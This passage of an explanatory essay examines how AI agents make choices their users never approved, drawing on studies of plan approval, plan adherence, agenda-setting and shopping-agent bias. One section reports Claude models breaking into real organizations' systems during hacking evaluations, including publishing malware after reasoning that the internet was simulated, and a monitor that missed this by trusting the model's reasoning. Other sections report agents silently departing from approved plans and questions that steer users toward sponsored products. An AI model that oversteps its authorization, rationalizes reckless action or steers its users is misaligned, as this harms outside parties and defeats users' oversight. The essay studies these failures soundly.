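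Claude Code most often stopped to offer users a choice of options. It did this about three times as often as it stopped to ask for confirmation, which accounted for 11 percent of stops. It also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is desirable if harder tasks leave more open, although Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

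These percentages are shares of stops, so they leave out every choice the agent settles without stopping. If two agents each meet a hundred open choices, and one asks about fifty while the other asks about five, their percentages will be identical as long as they ask for the same mix of reasons. Counting stops per task wouldn't solve the problem, since a rise could mean that the agent had become more careful or that users had become vaguer. Calculating the share of open choices that an agent brings to the user requires a list of those choices. Huang and colleagues had one because they had removed the information themselves, but nobody has one for an ordinary user's request.

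In 32 percent of interruptions of Claude Code, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, so at least some of them had seen the agent going ahead on a wrong idea. This evidence is partial, because users could interrupt only over what they noticed while the agent was working. Anthropic also relied on Claude to classify both the agent's stops and users' interruptions, and privacy rules kept its staff from inspecting the underlying sessions by hand.

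For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use coding agents daily or nearly so, on jobs that can last more than 19 hours. All 12 had difficulty reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One described silent choices as "forks in the road" where the agent could have made five different decisions and picked one as a matter of taste, though he didn't think it had any. Another watched an agent discard promising hypotheses without any visible reasoning. Written plans constrained the task as a whole but left open which directions to pursue and how to resolve ambiguities.

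One interviewee discovered by accident that an agent had written a sampling limit of 20 into an experiment where it should have been 2,000. The researcher may have specified 2,000, in which case the agent departed from what was authorized rather than deciding something the researcher forgot to mention. The finished results would look the same either way. The interviews can include only the cases that somebody eventually caught.

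A tool can show people these choices while the agent is still working. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, built SIDECAR, a second assistant beside the agent's chat that reads the agent's work in progress and lists decisions the agent appears to have made. Sixteen people prototyped web applications or generated short videos, once with SIDECAR and once without. Six discovered unwanted decisions mid-run. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, realised they wanted a different kind, and stepped in. Without SIDECAR, the same person understood what the agent was doing only when the finished interface appeared.

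Participants also learned what their own instructions had left open. One said the list had turned up "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about". The manager in the hotel case might react the same way if a panel showed her that the agent took "quiet" to mean few noise complaints.

Participants rated mental demand at a median of 5.0 out of 7 with SIDECAR and 2.5 without it. A designer with no coding background was shown gaps in an algorithm but did not want to hear about them, because she had deliberately left that layer to the agent. She would rather have known where it got the spacing and fonts. Other people had left details out by oversight, and an agent would have found it hard to tell from the prompts that her omission was deliberate. SIDECAR's list is also one model's interpretation of another's work, so it can miss choices too.

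### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability with exercises in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during such exercises. Anthropic had authorized the hacking on the false assumption that the models had no internet access, and its prompts told them this and that they were in a simulation. The internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises.

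The prompts authorized an attack on a fictional company's machines, but they also contained a false statement about the surroundings and did not specify which systems were in scope or limit where the models could look for the hidden information. Nobody had authorized an attack on a real organization, but it wasn't prohibited either, presumably because everyone involved thought it was impossible.

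In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident. The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the transcripts Anthropic analysed, the models alternated between reasoning and action with no human turn in between, so they had to interpret the evidence themselves.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of an exercise. The model recognized in its reasoning that the company was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the right name and was reachable. The model almost never tested that assumption. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. The missing statement of scope therefore seems to have mattered a lot.

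Claude Mythos 5 had to decide whether its surroundings were real. It published malicious software in a public repository, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. Early in the run, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it took the 2026 date displayed on the systems as a sign of staging, although the date was correct.

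Anthropic's July account largely accepted this reasoning. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed what their prompts told them. The September assessment partly retracted this view. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the run without the preceding context, and the copies were much more likely to conclude that the outputs came from a real system. Anthropic also edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incident to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

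This makes it harder to tell where the judgment was made. The model's written deliberation may have been partly a justification for a course it was already taking, even though the transcript shows it weighing the evidence, reaching a conclusion and acting on it. If that weighing had settled the action, stronger evidence on one side should have changed the action sooner than it did. An investigator who relied on the deliberation could make the same mistake as one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which missed the incident when run on the transcript because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

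The third model, an internal research model, spent considerable time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was inside a replica of it. Later it realised that a system it had broken into had no connection with the exercise, and it stopped. In July, Anthropic presented this as the behaviour it most wanted to see. But when Anthropic later re-ran the episode, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the stop may have been luck. The fourth incident, which Anthropic has examined only briefly, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to abort its task, failed, and then broke into outside systems. An agent can respond to a gap in its instructions by stopping only if the software gives it a way to stop.

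Anthropic was assessing its own models, and it has arranged for METR, an independent evaluation organization, to investigate as well. The exercises also differ from ordinary use because they instruct the model to attack something and run without the safeguards on Anthropic's released models. In a simulated version of such an exercise, which could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30 percent of the time.

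In its July account, Anthropic judged that the models would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. But the sentence about having no internet access would still have been false, and a model that encountered a real system would still have had to decide whether to trust the prompt or the evidence.

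## What approving a plan settles and what it does not

When an agent has to write a plan first, the user can see some of its choices before they take effect. A plan-then-execute agent lists the steps it intends to take, the user edits or approves the list, and the agent turns each step into concrete actions. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex offer this as a "plan mode".

In the hotel case, a plan could have shown the manager the agent's one-kilometre limit, and she could have changed it to ten minutes on foot. If she had read and approved the limit, she would have settled what "near" meant, even though the agent suggested the number.

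But a step in a plan is much less specific than the action that carries it out. Suppose the manager approves the step "Book a quiet hotel within one kilometre of the venue for the nights of 12 and 13 March, for under 200 euros a night". The agent then calls a booking tool, which needs a value for each of its parameters:

| Parameter | What the approved step settles |
|---|---|
| Check-in date | 12 March |
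| Check-out date | 14 March |
| Hotel | Any that fits the description |
| Rate | Any under 200 euros, refundable or not |
| Number of guests | Nothing, though one is a safe guess |
| Room type | Nothing |
| Breakfast | Nothing |
| Payment card | Nothing |

The step fixes two of the eight values and narrows two others. The rest have to come from the agent, the booking site's defaults or the developer's instructions. The manager may not care about most of them, but she would care if the agent charged her own card instead of the company's. She could insist on a plan that specifies all eight, but then she would be filling in most of the booking form herself. The plan also can't specify some values, because the agent writes it before searching and can't yet know which hotels have rooms.

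### Editing plans and supervising execution

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how 248 people worked with such an agent on six simulated tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and turned each main step of a plan into a single action. Some participants could edit the plan, some supervised the execution, some did both and some did neither. Those who supervised could approve each action, give feedback on it or specify a different one. Three of the initial plans were correct and three were flawed.

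Editing made the correct plans worse, lowering their scores on the researchers' quality scale from the maximum of 5 to averages between 4.3 and 4.8. Editing did help with the currency task, where the agent had put a purchase and a sale into one step. The agent performed only one action per step, so it skipped one of the transactions, and the task never succeeded with the original plan. When participants could edit the plan, the task succeeded in 10 to 13 percent of cases, which suggests that few of them had fixed the plan.

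Supervising the execution helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct but left the choice of itinerary open, and the agent often selected one that didn't match the request. Participants could catch this mistake only after the agent had made its selection. The task succeeded in 3 to 6 percent of cases without supervision and in 22 to 23 percent with it. Across all six tasks, though, neither kind of involvement reliably improved the results.

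Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, 79 to 97 percent trusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and group. Being able to edit the plans did not make participants better at telling good ones from bad. He et al. suggest that the clear, logical layout made the flawed plans look right. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

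This measure of misplaced trust is somewhat strict because it counts trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake, yet the flawed credit card plan led to the correct result in 78 percent of fully automatic runs. The currency plan is a clearer test because it never worked unedited. Of the participants who couldn't edit it, 80 to 89 percent trusted it. The flawed plans were also all for the tasks that people considered riskier, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a bad plan from that of a risky task.

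Even with a top-rated plan, the agent produced the wrong outcome in 235 of 717 cases. It filled in a parameter wrongly in 48.9 percent of these failures, produced no valid action in 48.5 percent, and chose the wrong action in only 2.6 percent. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. Current models are far more capable and would make fewer of these errors.

### Whether agents execute the plans they declare

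An agent can also depart from the plan's steps. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore separately grades the quality of a plan, the agent's adherence to it, and the correctness of the agent's tool calls. An agent may follow a plan that doesn't serve the request, or follow a good plan but pay with the wrong card.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested adherence in September 2026. A model wrote a plan and then worked in an ordinary agent loop, choosing one action at a time. The plan stayed in its context, but nothing forced the model to follow it. Afterwards, a rule-based program matched the declared steps to the recorded actions. A run counted as keeping its plan only if every step that the program could score appeared in the declared order, though the agent could take extra actions in between. These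 are the shares of runs that kept their plans:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Simulated household chores | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | Websites | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | Websites | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Agents kept long plans less often than short ones. On ALFWorld, they kept 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 percent of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is expected because each extra step is another chance to miss one. But if an agent had an 85 percent chance of completing each step in order, it would keep 44 percent of five-step plans and 32 percent of seven-step plans, a smaller decline than the one observed.

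The size of the gap is uncertain because people disagree about what following a plan means. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was only 0.35 with each other, and 0.31 and 0.34 with the program. The models in this test also wrote their own plans, which no user approved. Still, a person who approves a plan for an agent of this kind has little reason to assume that it will carry out every step.

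Developers can enforce a plan by building its structure into the software that runs the agent. On ALFWorld, the best method for doing this raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 48 to 92 percent. Part of that gain came from extra attempts, because the method tried several plans and kept the best result. Another method split the task into subgoals and worked through them, reaching 84 percent.

Oota and colleagues also had a model rate the ALFWorld plans, and the ratings barely correlated with whether the task succeeded. Both this and the trust result from the 2025 experiment suggest that reading a plan is a poor way to find out whether it will work.

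### What users complain about

Mittal and colleagues looked for such departures in users' accounts, collecting 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They read posts from each community until they had 15 that described a failure, then drew up categories from those 120 posts. A language model then searched larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed, which brought the total to 23 categories.

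GPT-5.1 classified the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. To check its labels, two of the researchers labelled 95 posts without seeing its answers. Averaged across the categories, 95 percent of GPT-5.1's labels were correct, but it found only 66 percent of the failures.

Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0 percent of the reported failures (instruction violation) and departed from the expected course in 11.5 percent (execution deviation). One user's complaint about execution deviation, as the researchers paraphrased it, was "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." This category also covers departures from a course of action that the user expected but had not approved. Agents failed to adapt to changed circumstances in only 0.5 percent of failures.

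These percentages are shares of complaints, not failure rates. If users reported 100 failures from a million tasks, 13 instruction violations would be 13 percent of the complaints but 0.0013 percent of the tasks. Nobody knows how many tasks the people on Reddit delegated without trouble. Users also can report only the failures they noticed, and they are more likely to post about the ones that annoyed them.

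Mittal and colleagues tested how well the Reddit posts reflect users' experience by showing scenarios to 73 experienced users. Excessive flattery or apology made up 1.3 percent of the failures reported on Reddit, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. Across all categories, the Reddit ranking had practically no correlation with how many people had experienced each failure. So the 0.5 percent figure doesn't show that agents rarely keep following outdated plans. A traveller whose agent did so may never learn that a better trip was available.

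### Showing which steps rest on guesses

An agent that follows its plan exactly will still fail if the plan rests on a mistake. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans their coding agents write. One described a plan that was impossible because of a network constraint documented deep in another team's wiki. The listed steps would not have revealed the constraint. Half of the interviewees had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the changes or expected to inspect the result.

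Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a code editor extension, to make such weaknesses easier to find. It instructs the agent to list its important assumptions and mark whether each one is based on evidence in the code, is based on a named outside source, will be tested later, or is simply asserted. For any assumption without evidence in the code, the agent must plan a test or explain what would follow if the assumption were false. The plan also lists what the agent inspected, what it could not reach, its main decisions with the alternatives it rejected, and the criteria for finishing each phase. The reviewer can comment on any of this or reject an assumption directly.

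A hotel plan in this format might label the venue's address as coming from the conference website and label the idea that few noise complaints mean a quiet room as a bare assertion, so the manager would know which to question first. The format is limited, though, because the agent lists and labels its own assumptions, and it can overlook some even when Waypoint makes it reread the plan for hidden ones.

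In the evaluation, 16 developers each planned two features for Karakeep, an existing bookmark manager. They used Waypoint for one and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. Agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans without human help.

| Result | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 20 | 6 |
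| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Requests about the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Accepted commitments from developers that the agent carried out | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |

With Waypoint, the developers spent more than twice as long on review and made more of their requests about substance. They also felt better able to judge the plan's assumptions and were more willing to let the agent proceed. But their scores on a quiz of their understanding did not differ significantly. This is a little worrying, since greater willingness to approve is an improvement only if it comes from better judgment. However, the quiz had only three questions, two of them about the existing software rather than the plan, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

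The difference in commitments carried out is large, but it can't be attributed to the plan's format alone, because Waypoint also instructs the agent to check each criterion during implementation and record the evidence. Six of the seven commitments that agents missed in ordinary plan mode concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages.

Checking the finished software would not have revealed all of these departures. All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of required behaviour, which did not cover the interface. One passed even though the agent stopped after the server-side work and never made the planned web and mobile changes.

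### When the agent should depart from the plan

A perfectly obedient agent would sometimes serve its user badly. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 attempts by coding agents to repair software, using plans the researchers supplied. The standard plan told the agent to find the fault, write a test that reproduces it, repair the code and check the repair. In some cases the agent wrote a faulty test, then kept trying to satisfy it. Without a plan, the same model skipped the test and repaired the fault, although it may have remembered the solution from its training.

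Such cases were exceptions. Removing the standard plan lowered the success rate of all four models, and reminding them of the plan every five steps generally raised their success rate. But the models did worse with a plan that lacked an important step than with no plan. The benefit of following a plan therefore depends heavily on its quality, which reviewers find hard to judge.

Oota and colleagues also found mixed results when they compared a method that fixes the whole plan in advance with one that revises the remaining steps as it goes. Revising worked better for all three models on household chores, but for only one of them on software repairs.

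Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, offers a theory of when to change a broken plan. After a flight cancellation, for example, an agent can repair the affected part, make a new plan, or give up and perhaps hand the problem to a person. Changing a plan has a cost because other people may have relied on it, including whoever approved it. In slightly simplified notation, repair is better than replanning when

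(C_new − C_repair) + σ × (D_new − D_repair) > Q

Here C is the cost of producing each plan, D is the number of actions it changes, Q is how much worse the repaired plan is than the new one, and σ is the price of each changed action. Suppose both plans cost nothing to produce, the repair changes two bookings, and a new plan changes seven but is worth 30 euros more. At 10 euros per change, the five extra changes cost 50 euros, so the agent should repair. At 5 euros per change, they cost 25 euros, so it should replan.

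Language models can make new plans with very little effort. Tewari shows that as the effort of planning approaches zero, the only remaining reason to keep a worse plan is that others depend on it. Somebody also has to choose σ, and a developer who sets it low has decided that the agent will abandon approved plans for small gains.

The theory helps decide which changes are worth making, but not whether the agent may make them without asking. It weighs the benefit of a change against the user's reliance on the plan, so a large enough benefit can justify any change. But an approval also limits the agent's authority, so a hotel at 300 euros is outside what the manager authorized, however good it is.

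Software designers differ on what an approval covers. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning*, a 2026 paper, describes a system in which the user must approve every proposed modification before the system replans. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) is more permissive, allowing several tool calls to carry out one approved decision without new approval if they stay within its scope. Felder and colleagues would also require renewed approval when the assumptions or evidence behind a plan change.

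A sensible rule is that the agent should ask again if a change would exceed the approved limits or remove a reason the user had for approving the plan. Buying the same room on the same terms from another site would do neither. Switching to a non-refundable rate would stay within the price limit but remove the free cancellation the manager may have been counting on. If the agent can't tell whether she was, it has good reason to ask, because she couldn't undo the purchase. The same rule can require the agent to ask even when it hasn't deviated from the plan. For example, if the conference has moved across town, booking the approved hotel would follow the plan but no longer serve its purpose.

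Asking has drawbacks too. The last suitable room may sell while the manager is on a plane. If her authorization allows it, the agent could reserve a refundable room and let her decide later. Frequent questions can also lead users to approve automatically. One developer told Felder and colleagues that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". The procedure in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) avoids some of these interruptions. When the plan leaves a consequential choice unresolved, the agent asks before doing any work that depends on it. It reviews its other material adjustments at the end, before it reports to the user.

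## When confirming means accepting the agent's selection

An agent that asks for confirmation can still leave its user little to decide. When the manager in the hotel case presses Confirm, she decides only whether the agent's pick is better than no booking.

Committees have the same problem. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes a group that was to choose a fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had narrowed the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, ruling out more than 99 percent before anyone voted. How much this matters depends on what the people who narrow the options want and how much the others know. Two older economic models each isolate one of these conditions.

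### Proposals that the human can only take or leave

In many American school districts of the 1970s, officials proposed a budget and residents could only vote for or against it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) calls the proposer the agenda setter. If voters reject the budget, they get a fallback that the law fixes in advance, such as no spending or last year's budget. In the paper's model, the setter knows what voters want and proposes the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fallback.

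With one human and one agent, the model comes down to simple arithmetic. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to order printer paper. She would like 10 boxes, and each box too many bothers her as much as each box too few. If she refuses the proposal she gets none, which is 10 boxes away from her ideal. She will therefore accept anything from 0 to 20 boxes, where either end leaves her exactly as well off as having none. The agent belongs to a shop that does best if she buys 18. It proposes 18, she compares that with nothing, and she accepts. Her decision is sensible, but she gets 8 boxes more than she wanted. (Romer and Rosenthal's basic setter wants as much as possible and would propose 20. They also consider a setter with an ideal amount of its own, which matches the case of 18.)

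The outcome depends heavily on what happens if she refuses. If a standing order brings 6 boxes unless she changes it, she will accept only 6 to 14, so the agent can sell her at most 14. If the standing order brings 10, she will refuse any change. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that as long as the fallback is below what the middle voter wants, lowering it never reduces the budget that passes and often raises it. They therefore warned that a proposal then before the US Congress, to review federal programmes from a base of zero, could increase spending. Legislators who can't let a popular programme lapse are in a weak position to refuse its budget.

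In the hotel case, a manager who asks a month ahead can refuse the agent's choice and look for a room herself. If she asks the evening before, with the city full, refusing may leave her without a room, and she will accept almost anything the agent proposes.

AI agents differ from the model in several ways, some of which favour the user. Romer and Rosenthal consider a single vote with no competing proposals, but an agent's user can usually say no and ask for something else, or try another agent. If asking again took no time or effort, the office manager would ask for 10 boxes. In the model, the setter also knows exactly how much the voters will accept, while an agent has to guess.

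Other differences make the user's position worse. Voters in the model know both the proposal and the fallback, but the manager doesn't know that there are two rates, so she can't hold out for better terms. The setter can't change the fallback, whereas an agent can influence what the user believes about it, for instance by reporting that the other hotels are nearly full.

Finally, the setter wants something different from the voters. An agent that wanted only what its user wanted, and knew what that was, would propose 10 boxes, and she would lose nothing from the narrowing. The model shows that a user's acceptance is weak evidence that she got what she wanted, since she would have accepted 3 boxes or 18, but it doesn't show that agents exploit their users.

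### Approving what one cannot check

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) introduced the distinction between formal and real authority to explain why bosses often don't overrule their subordinates even when they can. In its model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) each try to find out which of several projects are worthwhile. If the principal finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent finds out, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. If neither finds out, nothing goes ahead.

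Let the principal be informed with probability *E* = 0.1 and the agent with probability *e* = 0.9. The cases then divide as follows:

| Who is informed | Probability | Whose choice goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The principal, whatever the agent knows | 0.1 = 10% | The principal's |
| Only the agent | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | The agent's |
| Neither | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | None |

The principal has formal authority in every case but determines the outcome in only 10 percent of them.

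Approving without checking is still her best policy. Let *B* be the value to her of her own favourite project, and *α* the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite. Before the cost of finding out, her expected benefit is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

If *α* is 0.8, this comes to 0.1*B* + 0.648*B*, or about 0.75*B*. If she vetoed everything she couldn't check, she would get only 0.1*B*.

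The same number helps separate who decided from whether the principal lost anything. In a simple version of the model, *α* is the probability that both parties have the same favourite. When *α* is 0.8, about 65 of the agent's 81 percentage points come from projects that the principal would have picked too, and about 16 come from projects she would not have picked. She approves all of them, so her approvals don't show which ones she would have picked herself.

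How often real users catch a bad proposal is an empirical question, but the model suggests that they will check less as agents improve. The gain from a little more checking is proportional to (1 − *αe*)*B*. With *α* at 0.8, raising *e*, the agent's chance of being informed, from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers this quantity from 0.6*B* to 0.28*B*. Aghion and Tirole also find that principals approve more proposals without checking when they oversee many subordinates or when a decision is urgent. A person running ten agents at once, one of which has found the last room at a good price, faces both pressures.

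The model assumes that the agent's favourite project doesn't make the principal worse off than doing nothing. An AI agent that deletes the wrong files breaks this assumption, and approving its proposals without reading them could be worse than refusing them. The model also assumes that an uninformed agent admits it and recommends doing nothing. Huang and colleagues found that AI agents asked for help in fewer than a third of runs even when the goal was missing from their instructions. Some of the 9 percent could therefore become guesses that the user approves along with everything else.

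A standard argument for leaving decisions to an agent is also weaker when the agent is an AI. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate searches less if the boss often overrules him, which is one of their main reasons for giving subordinates formal authority. A deployed AI agent has no comparable reason to search less thoroughly for a user who checks its work.

Both models also have only two parties, while an AI agent brings in at least one more. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) argues that an AI system which proposes the menu of options can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. The vendor that trained the system then influences what managers get to approve, through choices that managers can neither inspect nor renegotiate. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after the training that vendors use to instil standards such as honesty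 and avoiding harm. After this training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation in business scenarios, even when circumstances justified a change. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) similarly argues that, in research, whoever controls which hypotheses and evidence people see can shape a decision without any right to approve it.

### Choices that users never knew about

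In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such selections in everyday use. They worked with blind and low-vision people, who often use the web through a screen reader, which reads a page aloud piece by piece. An agent can save them a lot of time, but they can't glance at the page to see the other options.

Four people used a browser agent for a week and made 638 requests, of which 576 were possible on the websites. The agent reported finishing 484 of these but had done only 189 correctly. It had failed at 113. In the other 182, the user hadn't stated some preference and the agent had gone ahead anyway. In 107 of those, the request lacked something the task needed, such as a travel date, or used a vague standard such as "best". In the remaining 75, several options fitted the request and the agent took one.

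One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water. The agent sorted the products by price and took the first, although other flavours cost the same and some had better ratings. The researchers had told the agent not to complete risky steps such as checkout, so the participant would still have had to place the order, but for a flavour the agent had picked only because it was listed first.

In follow-up interviews, Peng and colleagues found that in 95 percent of such situations the participants never realised there had been several valid options. One said, "Without this interview I wouldn't know there were several choices at the same price." The percentage is imprecise because the interviews covered only four people, with three ambiguous tasks each. Sighted users would presumably notice more, at least if they watched the agent work.

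The researchers then built Morae, an agent that pauses when it reaches a choice of this kind. At each step, Morae first takes any actions that would reveal the options, such as sorting a list. It then generates questions about possible ambiguities, for example whether several products fit the request, and answers each with yes, no, unanswerable or not important. If any answer is yes, Morae checks whether it has enough detail for the user to make an informed choice, and collects more if it doesn't. Once it has enough, it stops and presents the options in a small form that works with a screen reader.

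The order of these steps matters. An agent that asks about flavours before it has searched can't tell the user which ones are cheapest.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which needed a pause. An agent that was simply told to pause when preferences were unclear made 18.6 percent of the necessary pauses. OpenAI's Operator, a commercial agent, made 59.1 percent of them, and Morae made 69.8 percent. But about 40 percent of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong step, and it succeeded less often than Operator on tasks that needed no pause. Both agents are now old, and newer models would probably do better on all these measures.

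Ten other blind and low-vision people then compared Morae with Operator and TaxyAI, the agent that Morae is based on. They did tasks such as adding the highest-rated beer to a shopping cart and putting page numbers in a document.

| Average result | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the participant's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
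| Completion time | 56 seconds | 87 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Variety of choices (entropy) | 0.22 | 0.86 | 1.58 |

An entropy of 0 would mean that every participant ended up with the same option, so the low figure for TaxyAI suggests that the agent's usual selections were replacing differences between people. The variety under Morae doesn't by itself prove that participants had preferences, since people without a preference also pick different options when a form requires a choice. The number of choices that matched their preferences is better evidence, though it comes from ten people doing tasks the researchers selected.

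A question can also steer the user. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) reports a synthetic test in which one language model asked a simulated shopper a single question, and a separate model then recommended one of two products. Only the first model knew which product had a sponsor. In one example, one pair of headphones is more comfortable, the other is better in a different respect, and their battery life is equal. The first model asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about the omitted quality can truthfully answer "comfort", and the recommender then picks the more comfortable pair.

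With neutral questions, the recommender picked the sponsored product in 40 percent of cases. When Li instructed the questioner to leave out the rival's main strength, the share rose to 70 percent. A milder instruction, which only mentioned that the platform would benefit from one product, had no effect. The test shows that selective questions can change the recommendation, but it doesn't show whether shopping assistants ask them. Pausing for the user's input therefore doesn't guarantee that her preferences determine the selection.

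### What shopping agents select

An agent's selection would be less of a concern if the agent reliably chose on the options' merits. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ACES, a mock online shop. Each page showed eight Amazon listings for one kind of product, such as mouse pads or washing machines, in two rows of four. The agent's instructions were to buy something that would suit a typical person, and they included no preferences.

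The researchers created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories. They shuffled the products' positions, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. So a product's quality couldn't explain any advantage that came with a position or a label.

To estimate the effects, they fitted a model that gives each listing a score *U*, made up of contributions from its price, position and so on. A listing's chance of selection is exp(*U*) divided by the sum of exp(*U*) over all eight listings. A feature that adds *d* to the score multiplies the odds of selection by exp(*d*). For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the "Overall Pick" label adds 1.897, which multiplies the odds by about 6.7. A product with a 10 percent chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the label raises its odds to about 0.74 and its chance to 42.6 percent. The table applies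 the same calculation to other changes, always starting from a 10 percent chance:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Gains an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Gains 0.1 in its average rating | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

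For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving an item up a row raised its chance of being selected about as much as halving its price. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the two on the right. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference for Claude or GPT-4.1 and only reduced the effect for Gemini. Position mattered even when the agent received a plain ranked list of data instead of a web page.

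All three agents also weighed the products' merits, preferring cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed ones, but they sometimes failed simple tests. When one listing had a rating 0.1 higher than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 4 bought something else in 28.7 percent of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15 percent.

When someone delegates a purchase to an agent, the product they get can depend on which model the agent uses. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini picked it about 25 percent of the time from the same eight watches. During the research, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The model's most frequent choices of office lamp and toilet paper both changed, and the shares of one watch and one washing machine brand fell by about 25 percentage points. The preview version had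 slightly favoured products in the bottom row, while the official release favoured those in the top row. A customer who gave the same instruction before and after the update could receive a different lamp, even though neither she nor the shop had changed anything.

Sellers can also influence the selection. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description in each category, without inventing features. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but a quarter produced large gains. GPT-4.1 bought one mouse pad 21.8 percentage points more often after the rewrite.

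ACES measures what agents choose when the user gives them almost no instructions. In a further test, the researchers told the agents to ignore position and prioritise price. For Claude, a 10 percent price cut then raised the odds of selection by 81 percent, up from about 20 percent, and the "Overall Pick" label lost nearly all its effect. The agents still favoured some positions, but a single stated preference now determined much of their choice. The experiment has no human comparison group, and people also favour the top of a page. As *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) points out, the experiment treats the agent as the final decision maker, so it doesn't show how many of these purchases a user would have refused.

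The models date from 2025, but the position effect has persisted. *A Cue's Hidden Price*, an October 2026 audit, found that shopping agents still disproportionately select the first option. When prices were equal, every model almost always chose it, though a higher price could cancel its advantage. According to the audit, averaging over both orders can hide the effect, because an agent that always takes the first of two products will pick each half the time and appear indifferent.

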